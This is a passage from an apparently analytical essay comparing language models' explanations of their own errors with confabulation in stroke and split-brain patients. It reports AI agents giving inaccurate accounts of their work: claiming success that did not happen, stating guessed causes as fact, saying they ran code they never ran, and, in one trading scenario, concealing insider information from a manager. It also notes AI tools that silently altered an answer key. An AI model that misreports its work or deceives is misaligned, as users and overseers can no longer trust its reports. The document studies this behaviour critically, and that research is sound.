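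Another agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. A developer might accept the button as a reasonable substitute, but the agent did not present it as one. Both reports came before anyone complained. Clear cases of a model redefining the task after a complaint are harder to find, so this is the least well-documented of the four kinds.

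A few agents blamed a tool. An agent investigating why a program's closing message had not appeared said that the tool, Fractor, does not print this message in a dry run (a trial that changes no files). The user then supplied a dry run that included the message. In a case involving sound, one assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", though no test had isolated it as the cause. In both cases the agent was diagnosing a fault and not necessarily defending its own work, but it reported a possible cause as a definite one.

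Unsupported causes of this sort made up 25 of the 339 claims. Their true share could be higher, because users probably notice a failing program more readily than a wrong explanation of the failure. A developer who gets the program working another way may never learn that the agent's explanation was wrong.

### What admitted errors can and cannot show

All 339 claims come from conversations in which the agent eventually backed down, so the sample excludes agents that wrongly kept insisting they were right. The study therefore can't show how often agents refuse to admit an error, or how often they make an excuse before admitting one. Measuring either would require choosing errors another way, for instance by checking the work first and then reading what the agent said about it.

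A model's admission doesn't establish that it made an error. For 56 of the 395 claims, the agent had admitted an error, but the surviving records did not show what state the work was in. Many of those admissions may have been correct, but a model that tends to agree with its user could retract a true claim as readily as a false one, so the researchers were right to look for independent evidence.

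When the records were good enough, the agents could often correct themselves by checking them. One agent reported that the number of pending tasks in a project had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how this had happened, the agent listed the files, found six old ones and four new ones, and corrected the total to 10. It based the correction on the files, so a different set of files would have led to a different total.

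The agent found the right number in the list of files, but nothing there could show why it had written 14. Similarly, in the database case, the agent's second look explained why the repair had failed, but not why the agent had reported that it worked. A user could easily mistake the first kind of explanation for the second, because either would answer the question "What went wrong?"

Clearing up a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded work by the agent, though in half the cases the work took less than 5.57 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other conversations. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still did not work, and an accurate report would not have removed it.

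The researchers chose 500 sessions at random so that their estimate of how common false claims are would not depend on complaints or admissions. They took one report of work from each session where they could, which gave 435 reports. One researcher compared every report with the records and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

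This is a high rate, but it applies to whole reports, and a report typically makes several claims. The 409 reports that the researchers later used to test an automatic detector contained 2,356 claims to judge, nearly six per report. The category also includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. The developers had chosen to share their sessions from public projects, so the rate may not hold for companies' private code. The agents also wrote these reports before anyone had objected, so even the random sample does not show how often they make excuses.

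### Taking the blame

Models also apologise, often giving a reason. One of Mowshowitz's readers described spending about 90 minutes with o3 on a routine task that turned out to be impossible. o3 kept referring to buttons and functions that did not exist. Whenever the user said something wasn't there, it replied along the lines of "oh sorry I'm thinking of an outdated version" and described another way to do the task.

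An outdated version is a plausible cause, because a model's training data may describe an older release of the software. But o3's replacement instructions were also repeatedly wrong, which suggests that old information was not the only problem. The apology may have made matters worse by implying that o3 had now switched to the current version.

Another reader told o3 that he had caught it being bored. It replied that its focus had drifted. Asked to explain, it mentioned a "strong autopilot bias towards completeness" and said that its attention gets stuck on the wrong part of a problem if it can't solve the problem in one go. The reader suspected that his own word "bored" had shifted the conversation into a different genre. If he had called o3 confused instead, it might well have described some confusion. Two readers' comments are weak evidence, but the second identifies the problem with such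 confessions, which sound like observations but may be elaborations of the question.

A model that responds to a correction by saying its focus drifted has fully admitted the failure, and its explanation can only be wrong about the cause. Patients with anosognosia rarely admit this much. Even a patient who explains not moving a paralyzed arm by saying "I didn't want to" is implying that the arm works.

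In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) collected such explanations more systematically by giving six models the same task. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", and the models had to match each answer with its writer's age and sex. Stereotypes were likely to mislead, because the youngest had written the most formal answer and the oldest had written about season tickets for ice hockey. In 603 sessions, Lee revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

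The models almost never blamed anything external. Lee searched the explanations for phrases that, for example, called the text misleading or stood by the original reasoning, and found them in 4 of the 603. A second search looked for the word "stereotype" and its relatives:

| Model | Explanations | Blamed something external | Mentioned stereotyping | Correct matches without hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
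| Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 0 | 18 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 0 | 10 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 114 | 1 | 16 | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 113 | 0 | 5 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 114 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 114 | 3 | 68 | 23% |

The figure of 4 in 603 covers many sessions that contained no error to excuse, so it is not the rate of excuses among errors. In the condition without hints, for example, 83 of 219 sessions were entirely correct. But excuses were still rare after errors. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 made at least one mistake in 108 of their 126 sessions in that condition, so most of their explanations must have followed a mistake. Across all conditions, these three models gave 341 explanations, and only 3 blamed something external.

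DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model by a wide margin. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in some of those it acknowledged that it had taken enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. It also opened 108 of the 114 by thanking the user, which no other model did. Yet in the condition without hints, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23% compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and the highest average confidence, 88%. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgement, and that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of the process behind the answer.

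This conclusion depends heavily on one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models generally mentioned stereotyping more often. It came up in about 19% of the explanations from Claude Fable 5 and from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in about 2% of those from GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4's explanations that it had stereotyped may also be correct, since a model that relied heavily on stereotypes would do badly at this task. Its larger number of errors can't fully explain why it mentioned stereotyping so often, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o made nearly as many errors and rarely mentioned it. The difference could come from how each company trains its models to apologise, but even then DeepSeek V4's explanations could be accurate.

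DeepSeek V4 had no chance to learn from its confessions between sessions, because each session started afresh. Lee suggests testing whether a good diagnosis improves performance by showing the same model the three answers in a new order after the reveal, within one session. The model would already have seen the right answers, so new texts would make a better test.

The study used only three texts on one topic in one language, which limits how far its findings generalise. Lee has since lost the signed originals. The searches matched word patterns, and no second person checked the coding, so they could have missed a subtle excuse. They also could not show whether a model that mentioned stereotyping was blaming itself. While preparing the study, Lee used AI tools that invented a quotation and a code review and altered the answer key without reporting it. Lee caught all three problems by hand.

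Lee's task also left little room for excuses, because the models had no tools to blame and had not claimed to carry out any action. Lee presented the correct answers as settled and asked what had led to the original choices, which invited the models to explain their own reasoning. In the prime number conversation, o3 had already claimed to have run a program, so admitting the truth would have meant withdrawing that claim too. The low rate of external blame in Lee's task therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate among coding agents.

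### Whether newer models make fewer excuses

Developers now test for some of these behaviours and publish the results in system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic (2026) published one in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, cites the card as showing that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, so some of this large gap may reflect the model's size and not only its age.

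*Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the earlier April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions, and fewer "hallucinated inputs". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same summary, explains that these are cases where Claude claims to have tools that nobody gave it, or makes up the content of a missing input. o3 did the first with Python. Claude Opus 5, which came after Mythos Preview, did the second with "see the below", so better average results have not removed the behaviour.

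Progress hasn't been steady, either. MASK, one of the tests in that summary, measures whether a model under pressure will assert something it otherwise treats as false. Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4% of cases, which equalled the best previous result, but the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had fallen to 90.3% and 89.1%.

Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of real coding sessions by Tang and others, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agent failures. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. The share can grow because other problems have become rarer, and agents now work for longer between reports, so each report covers more work that they could describe wrongly. Users also give better models harder work, while developers' tests use fixed tasks.

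Lee's results allow one comparison across generations, between OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026. The newer model was more accurate (63% versus 25%) and less confident on average (64% versus 86%). It declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes saying that nobody can reliably infer age or sex from an anonymous text, whereas GPT-4o never declined. GPT-4o never blamed external factors for its errors and GPT-5.6 Sol did so once, which is too few cases to show a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had fewer occasions to make excuses because it made fewer confident mistakes.

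None of these results is a count of excuses, and there seems to be no published count that compares older and newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's card for its November 2026 models has separate sections on impossible tasks, self-serving bias and honesty, which are all closely related to the subject. For a direct test, researchers would have to produce an error whose cause they know, point it out to each model in the same words, and sort the replies. So far, there is good evidence that some newer models misreport their work less often, but not that they explain their remaining errors more accurately.

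## What counts as a confabulated explanation

When a paralyzed patient blames arthritis, or a language model's output attributes an error to a copying slip, the explanation names the wrong cause. Such an explanation could be a lie, a guess or an honest mistake. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish confabulation from all three, but they disagree about what it covers.

### From false memories to ill-grounded claims

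In the early 1900s, the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke began using the word "confabulation" for the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that often follows years of heavy drinking. *What is confabulation?* (Hirstein, 2009) gives the example of a man who says he spent yesterday doing the year-end inventory at the office, although he retired 20 years ago.

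On this traditional definition, a confabulation is a false report about a memory. The paralysed patients' excuses would not qualify, since "I have arthritis" is not a memory of anything. Hirstein finds the definition faulty even for patients with memory disorders. A patient who has named the wrong day four times in a row may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and that answer is true but just as unfounded as the others. Some patients confabulate by drawing or pointing instead of speaking. Patients also make up many of their stories on the spot instead of drawing on a memory.

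During the twentieth century, doctors extended the term "confabulation" to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, including the reasons they give for not moving. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch described confabulation as "honest lying", which suggests a broader definition of it as any false claim made without intent to deceive. That definition would include ordinary memory errors, such as misremembering a train time, but exclude answers that are correct by luck, such as "Tuesday".

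Hirstein's own definition has six conditions. A person confabulates if:

1. she makes a claim, in words or in some other way;
2. she believes it;
3. her thought is ill-grounded, so the evidence does not properly support it;
4. she does not know this;
5. she should know it;
6. she is confident.

Hirstein traces clinical confabulation to two failures in the brain. The patient loses a source of knowledge, such as the sense of the left arm, and the processes that would normally check and reject a bad answer also fail. The frontal parts of the brain do much of this checking, which would explain why some people with severe memory loss but intact frontal areas freely admit that they can't remember.

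The sixth condition fits many patients but not every excuse. Mrs M. hesitated before she told Ramachandran that she hadn't wanted to point. It would be odd to count "Because I didn't want to" as a confabulation when a patient says it promptly but not when she pauses first.

### Whether the speaker should know better

Most of the dispute is about the fifth condition of Hirstein's definition. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) objects that people have no duty to know what they cannot find out. His example is a consumer study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers praised the knit or the sheerness and denied that position had mattered. If the shoppers could not detect the effect of position by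 introspection, they had no duty to know about it, so Hirstein's definition would wrongly exclude their explanations from confabulation.

Murray and Finocchiaro point out in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* that Hirstein means "should" in a functional sense, as in "a car in good order should move." This answers the objection for patients, because a car with a dead engine should move even though it can't. It doesn't help with the shoppers, whose brains were presumably working normally. It isn't clear what "should" would refer to for a language model. A network that has learned to continue text plausibly may be working as it was trained to when it invents a forgotten carry to explain an arithmetic error.

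In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) defines confabulation, without reference to fault, as giving an ill-grounded explanation of an attitude or choice because its real causes are hidden from introspection or otherwise hard to reach. She quotes a similar definition by Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, in which someone who doesn't know the answer to a question gives one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", without meaning to deceive. Coltheart's later paper, *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), attributes this habit to a general human drive to understand causes. On this view, brain damage gives patients an abnormal experience, but they explain it in a normal way.

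Other accounts focus on how confabulation benefits people. Murray and Finocchiaro cite Sullivan-Bissett's argument that it helps people understand themselves by fitting their behaviour into a pattern of good reasons. Their own view is that it is a kind of wilful ignorance that makes people more predictable to each other and relationships more resilient. A confabulation may also give personal meaning to a bewildering experience, as Mirna's story that her late husband had left her his hands might have done. These benefits may explain why people confabulate, but they don't distinguish confabulations from well-grounded explanations, which can also be flattering or meaningful.

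Bernecker's own definition covers only memory, but unlike the others, it requires a genuine memory to depend on the past experience. If the experience had been different, the memory would have been different too. In his example, a depressed woman named Jane recalls everyone she meets as unfriendly. One of them, Jennifer, really was unfriendly to her, so Jane's recollection is true, and the meeting helped cause it. But Jane would have recalled the same thing if Jennifer had been kind, so Bernecker doesn't count her recollection as a memory.

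The definitions give different verdicts on the same three cases:

| Definition | A paralysed patient blames arthritis | A shopper praises the knit | An answer is right by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False memory report | No | No | No |
| "Honest lying" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hirstein | Yes, if confident | Doubtful | Yes |
| Bortolotti | Only if extended beyond attitudes and choices | Yes | Yes |
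| Coltheart and Turner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bernecker | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, for memories |

We can define confabulation for both people and programs by combining Bortolotti's idea of an ill-grounded explanation with Bernecker's idea of dependence. An explanation is a confabulation if the speaker presents it as the actual cause, the actual cause did not shape it, and it does not serve to mislead anyone. A confabulated explanation can still be true by accident. The speaker need not be at fault or feel confident, and the definition leaves open whether a language model believes anything.

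### Lies, guesses and honest mistakes

A lie and a confabulation can consist of the same words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as an output that misrepresents what the system knows and is intended both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Researchers can't observe a model's intent directly, so they often compare its statements with its record. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent the relevant facts and counts its behaviour as deceptive if it misrepresents them. In the paper's example, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent claims to have downloaded it.

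This agent is hard to classify. The correct information was in its context, so it had access to evidence of the failure. But it may have made a mistake in using that information, and the mismatch between the information and its report doesn't by itself show that the false report served a purpose.

Changing what the listener knows gives better evidence, because a lie only works on someone who doesn't already know the truth. Shkolnikov had two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, play a trader reporting to a manager after using inside information. Both leaned further towards concealment when the manager did not know where the tip came from, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how the questions were worded. With positively framed questions it was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed questions it was 8 and 1.

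A guess is not a confabulation if the speaker offers it as a guess. "I may have been thinking of an outdated version" would have been a fair reply from o3, but it made the claim without the "may". A guess is harder to tell from a confabulation when a witness admits that she doesn't remember and an interviewer presses her to answer anyway. Hirstein notes that this is a powerful way to produce false memories in healthy people. The witness may come to take her guess for a memory while still wording it the same way.

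Bortolotti separates honest error from confabulation by imagining three shoppers who all say they chose their stockings for their brightness. Sylvia did choose hers because they seemed brightest. She is mistaken about their brightness, but she gives her real reason, so her error is honest. Roberto chose his because of their position, so he confabulates. Swati also chose by position, but she took "Why?" as a request to justify her choice rather than to explain what caused it.

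Bortolotti raises the possibility that the position of the stockings made them look brighter to Sylvia. Her case would then be harder to classify, because her explanation would correctly identify the last step before her choice but leave out how position affected what she saw. Similarly, a paralysed patient who feels the arm go up and says "I moved it" would be sincerely reporting a misleading experience.

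### Unconcern, and invented facts

Someone can also know about a failure and not mind it. Babinski called this anosodiaphoria, and *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) applies the word to language models. Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents and had ten systems review them. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning missed 23.1% of the contradictions when one agent read the whole document. It missed 73.8% when five agents each reviewed a part and the system combined their reviews.

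In one of these runs, the final report on a contract flagged none of the contract's four contradictions. Yet in private notes that Fukui collected during the task, an agent had written that the contract looked mutual "on the surface" but was actually one-sided. Fukui concludes that the system detected the defect and did not treat it as one.

The notes don't quite support this. The planted faults were contradictions between clauses, which are a different fault from favouring one party throughout the contract. The agents may have noticed the bias and missed the contradictions, which would be ordinary unawareness. Fukui also tried to measure how often such unconcern occurs, but the automatic judge's precision varied from about 17% to 50% depending on the version of its instructions, so there is no usable rate.

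Finally, many falsehoods that people call hallucinations are about the world, not the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it.

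Sarkar counts this reply as a failed explanation, but it looks more like a second invented fact, because it is about what the databases contain, not how ChatGPT arrived at the citation. "I found it on Westlaw" would have been a self-explanation, as was o3's claim that it had generated a prime number with Python.

### Three routes from a cause to an explanation

Patients and models can get information about their own failures by reading a record of what happened, such as a doctor's report or a coding agent's log. They can also monitor their own processing, as when a patient feels the arm fail to rise or a model uses intermediate values left over from computing the answer.

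People and models can also infer a cause from general knowledge, for example that people often forget to carry a digit or that old people often have arthritis. Such an inference can be correct, but it would have been the same if something else had gone wrong, so it gives no access to what actually went wrong. Only records and monitoring carry information about the particular cause.

In practice, an explanation can draw on more than one route. The wrong answer can be a clue to the error. If someone answers 308 to 17 times 24, that fits a forgotten carry better than most wrong answers would. But anyone who sees the answer has that clue, so a good explanation based on it is not evidence of monitoring.

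Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires a model's report on its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state to count as introspective. For example, a model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may write this only because of its training. The state must also influence the report inside the network rather than through text the model has already written, because reading that text is different from monitoring the state. Lindsey also requires the network to represent the state as its own before or while it reports it.

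That last requirement is stricter than access needs to be. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a weaker definition, under which introspection is an accurate report causally linked to the internal state it describes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show that a simple rule could meet this definition. The rule could print a warning whenever a network's internal values grew too large, and so detect tampering reliably without anything like self-reflection. They reasonably decline to call this introspection in a strong sense. But the warning would still depend on the internal state, just as a smoke alarm's noise depends on smoke even though the alarm has no concept of fire. If an explanation of a failure depended on the failure's cause in this way, it would not be a confabulation.

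Sarkar argues that language models cannot monitor their own computation. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and generates more text. If this second run has no information about the computation behind the first answer, the new text cannot reflect that computation. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain. Sarkar contrasts them with citations that a separate mechanism attaches to an answer, which a user can check.

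The argument is valid, but nearly everything depends on the "if", since a transformer may still have usable traces of that computation.

### A hundred identical errors

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates Lindsey's second condition as a test of whether changing the internal property changes the report. To apply this test to an excuse, researchers must vary the cause of the error and hold everything else fixed, including the wrong answer, the record and the general knowledge the model can draw on.

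Suppose a model answers 308 in 100 separate runs. In 50 of them, researchers have disturbed whatever part of the network handles carrying. In the other 50, they have made it recall a wrong answer from memory. The text is identical in all 100. They then describe both causes to the model and ask which was at work. The share of correct answers depends on how much the answer shifts with the cause:

share correct = ½ + ½ × [P("carrying" | carrying failed) − P("carrying" | recall failed)]

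A model that always blames carrying is right exactly 50 times, because the two probabilities are equal. A model that picks at random is right about 50 times, usually between 40 and 60. Neither has access to the cause, although about half of their explanations are true. If a model is right 90 times, the difference between the probabilities is 0.8, and random picking would score that high less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. Random picking scores 60 or higher about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 would be harder to interpret, and the researchers would need more runs.

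Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a way to measure what an explainer is missing. The "observability gap" compares the information that the available signals O carry about the causes C, written I(O;C), with the total uncertainty about the causes, H(C):

gap = 1 − I(O;C) / H(C)

With two equally likely causes, the uncertainty is one bit. Someone who sees only the identical texts has no information about which cause was at work, so the gap is 1. If the model is right in 45 of the 50 runs of each kind, its answers provide about 0.53 bits of information about the cause, and its gap is at most about 0.47. An explanation doesn't narrow the gap just by being coherent. In one of Chacón Sartori's experiments, where the real mechanism was hard to observe, models often chose an action that worked but gave the wrong reason for it.

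Because the log is the same in every run, a model could only score 90 through monitoring. A model that scores 50 might still explain other errors correctly by reading a log. Researchers could test this by varying the log with the cause and checking whether the explanation changes too. Choosing between two causes is also easier than naming one unprompted, so a model could pass the test and still tell an ordinary user, out of habit, that it forgot to carry the one.

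The test is less exact with patients because doctors can't randomly assign strokes. But they can vary what stops an arm from moving, for instance by secretly holding a healthy arm still on some trials, and compare the explanations.

### Asking an outsider

A second test is to give the same record to someone else. If that person explains the error just as well, the original explanation is no evidence of inside information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such information with hunger, which you feel but others have to infer from your face, your words or measurements of your body.

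*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. A model wrote a sentence and then judged its own temperature, and other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model's judgement followed the sentence's style rather than the real temperature, and it was no more accurate than the other models' judgements.

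Temperature is an unfavourable case for the model, though. The program normally applies it after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the network, like an outsider, can infer the setting only from the text. The causes of an arithmetic error lie inside the network, where self-monitoring has a better chance of detecting them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, judges the evidence for such self-monitoring to be mixed.

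An exact copy of the model that reads the whole conversation can't serve as the outsider, because it computes the same intermediate values. A different model may be worse at diagnosing errors, so a fair comparison would have each model explain both its own errors and the other's. Even then, a model could do better on its own errors because it learned about its usual habits in training. Only varying the cause of the error can distinguish this general self-knowledge from information about what went wrong this time.

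### A number that was never chosen

Sometimes there is no earlier fact to report. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He later asked them which option they had chosen.

Every run had the same text up to "DONE". A standard language model's internal state is always the same for a given text, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. The models could in principle have chosen the same option every time, but their later answers were spread over all ten options. They therefore made the choice only when they answered the question about it.

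The models could stick to a secret choice when the context stated one. If the stated choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate check, both models recovered the value behind the established choice in all 160 cases. When the context supplied both a choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason, but they also explained choices that had arisen only through random sampling.

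The result applies to a model that writes nothing before "DONE". A model with a reasoning trace could make a real choice by writing "7" in the trace, but that choice would be lost if the system deleted the trace. If the model later output "7", it might be remembering, guessing or choosing for the first time, and the reply alone would not show which.

A choice that was never made has no cause for an explanation to get right or wrong, or for researchers to vary. Researchers can instead compare runs with and without a choice. In the runs without one, a model that could tell whether it had chosen would answer "I hadn't picked one", but these models named a number. Patients are also asked questions with false assumptions. When Feinberg asked Mirna why she had got rid of her husband's hands, she had no true reason to give because she hadn't done it.

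### The argument in premises

With these definitions, the comparison between patients and models becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Patients who deny their paralysis explain failed movements without access to the cause, and not in order to mislead.
2. Language models explain their errors without access to the cause, and not in order to mislead.
3. Any explanation presented as fact under those conditions is a confabulation.

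It follows that both confabulate in the same sense.

The first premise would fail if the paralysis shaped the excuses. For instance, patients might register the paralysis without being able to say so, and give different excuses for a paralysed arm than for a healthy arm that someone was holding still. The premise would also fail if patients knew about the paralysis and were hiding it. If they really felt the arm move, the premise would fail only in part, because that feeling could make "I moved my arm" an honest error but would not explain "I have arthritis".

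The second premise is false if it covers everything models say about their mistakes, because the coding agent that recounted its pending tasks got the new total from the files. The premise is plausible only for explanations of why the network produced the error. If a model correctly identified, say, 90 out of 100 causes that an outsider could not identify, that would refute the premise for that kind of error, though not necessarily for others. Evidence that a model changes its excuses to exploit what the user doesn't know would also refute it, because such excuses would be closer to lies.

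The third premise is a decision about how to use a word. Under Hirstein's definition, a confabulator must believe the claim, so a reader who doubts that models believe anything could accept the first two premises and still deny that models confabulate. Accepting all three premises would not show that the patients' and models' excuses have the same origin. The patients lost a source of information about their paralyzed arm, while a language model may never have had such a source about its own computation.

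## Whether patients' excuses are made without access to the cause

Split-brain patients are a better place to start than stroke patients, because the experimenter decides which half of the brain receives which information. With a stroke patient, nobody can be sure how much information about the paralysed arm reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech. Surgeons treated split-brain patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain.

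### The shovel and the chicken shed

Information from the right of where a person is looking goes first to the left hemisphere, and information from the left goes first to the right hemisphere. Normally the hemispheres then share it. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga used this wiring. He flashed pictures to one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for patients to move their eyes towards them. Patients could name pictures on the right, because the left hemisphere controls speech in most people. They couldn't name pictures on the left, but they could pick out the matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

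*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) retells Gazzaniga's best-known experiment. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, and asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. The patient's right hand chose a chicken to go with the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel to go with the snow. When asked why, the patient said that it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

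The left hemisphere produced this answer without access to the picture of snow, which was the reason for choosing the shovel. It had access to the claw and the two chosen cards, so a link between chickens and shovels was a sensible guess, but the patient didn't present it as a guess. If the right hemisphere had received a picture of a vegetable garden instead, and the left hand had again chosen the shovel, the patient would presumably have given the same explanation. The explanation therefore fails the test of whether a different cause would have led to a different answer.

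Gazzaniga's team also flashed written commands. One patient, P.S., could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When his right hemisphere received the words "stand up", he stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said "Oh, I needed to stretch". Marinsek and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which a patient said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Gazzaniga came to call the left hemisphere an "interpreter", meaning that it produces a running account of the person's behaviour, including behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain.

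It is less clear why patients give such reasons instead of saying "I don't know". According to LeDoux and colleagues, the researchers borrowed the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens causes stress, which people try to relieve. On this view, a patient who finds himself standing up without having decided to would feel better once he had a reason. But LeDoux and colleagues also say that the patients reacted calmly to these events, so there may not have been much stress to relieve.

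### How separate the two hemispheres are

Later research has complicated the split-brain cases. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the surgery does to consciousness, concludes that patients can report when something appears anywhere in their visual field, and where it is. They can do this with either hand and even in words. When patients in the early experiments said that they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

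The surgery also affects some visual tasks much more than others. Most patients can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field are the same, but they can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if they were longer. The review offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. Information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may pick up cues from movements that the other causes, such as a slight twitch of the eyes or face.

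Myers (1984) found that split-brain patients couldn't name complex pictures shown on the left, but could often say something relevant about them, such as the category or context. So the man with the shovel might have had a vague sense of winter or the outdoors. His answer showed no sign of this, but one answer doesn't rule out that some information about the snow had crossed between his hemispheres.

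A split-brain patient can also be unaware that information is missing. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed a patient called DDC two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked whether they were the same and how confident he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but not when they were on opposite sides. Yet he gave the highest confidence rating on 52% of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21% of the same-side trials.

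DDC also remarked that the task was much easier with one shape on each side. It is easier for healthy people, because both shapes are then near the centre of their vision. His confidence therefore seems to have depended on how hard the task looked rather than on how well he was doing. Pinto and colleagues can't rule out that the surgery gave DDC a specific form of anosognosia, but they think it more likely that he no longer joins the two sides automatically and can still combine them deliberately.

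In a second experiment, DDC had to combine two signals. A circle or a square appeared on one side, and then a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. He had to report the shape if he saw a question mark and choose the X if he saw an X. He could do this even when the two signals were on opposite sides. So the amount of information that crosses between the hemispheres depends on the task, and a free answer to "Why did you do that?" may not include all the information that the speaking hemisphere has.

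Even so, the split-brain cases show that people can produce a plausible explanation without the relevant information and without noticing that they lack it. In the "stand up" experiment, the researchers supplied the cause themselves, and the patient fluently gave another one. These cases do not establish whether paralysed patients are doing the same thing.

### From surgery to stroke

Ramachandran proposed in 1996 that the left hemisphere makes small discrepancies fit what the person already believes. If a discrepancy grows large enough, a "devil's advocate" in the right hemisphere forces a new interpretation of the facts. On this account, a stroke in the right hemisphere stops that correction, while the left hemisphere keeps explaining discrepancies away. The patient then treats a motionless arm as another small discrepancy and blames it on arthritis, for example.

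Marinsek and colleagues collect evidence for a similar division of labour. In one experiment, people with damage to the right hemisphere read pairs of sentences that made sense together, although one sentence in each pair was misleading by itself. They made more wrong inferences than healthy people, especially when the misleading sentence came first, as if they couldn't give up their first interpretation. Marinsek and colleagues also cite the study by Marcel's team, in which only patients with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability at a task they had just failed.

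Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, tries to explain why anosognosia is more common after damage to the right hemisphere, even though brain scans show mostly left-hemisphere activity when healthy people make judgements about themselves. Daini proposes that the damage leaves the interpreter in the left hemisphere intact but disconnects it from what the right hemisphere processes, including signals from the left arm. The stroke need not hit the corpus callosum, because damage within the right hemisphere could disrupt communication between the hemispheres.

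In Daini's theory, information about the paralysis doesn't reach the system that explains behaviour, whereas in Ramachandran's it could reach that system and still fail to change the patient's mind. Only Daini's theory makes the paralysed patient much like the man with the shovel, and Daini acknowledges that it still needs to be validated.

Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a barbiturate into an artery that supplies one hemisphere, which briefly disables that hemisphere and paralyses the opposite arm. Adair (1997), in *Anosognosia*, used injections on the right as a model of anosognosia and gave the left hemisphere explicit information about the left arm. This did not help, though it should have if patients denied the paralysis only because they lacked that information.

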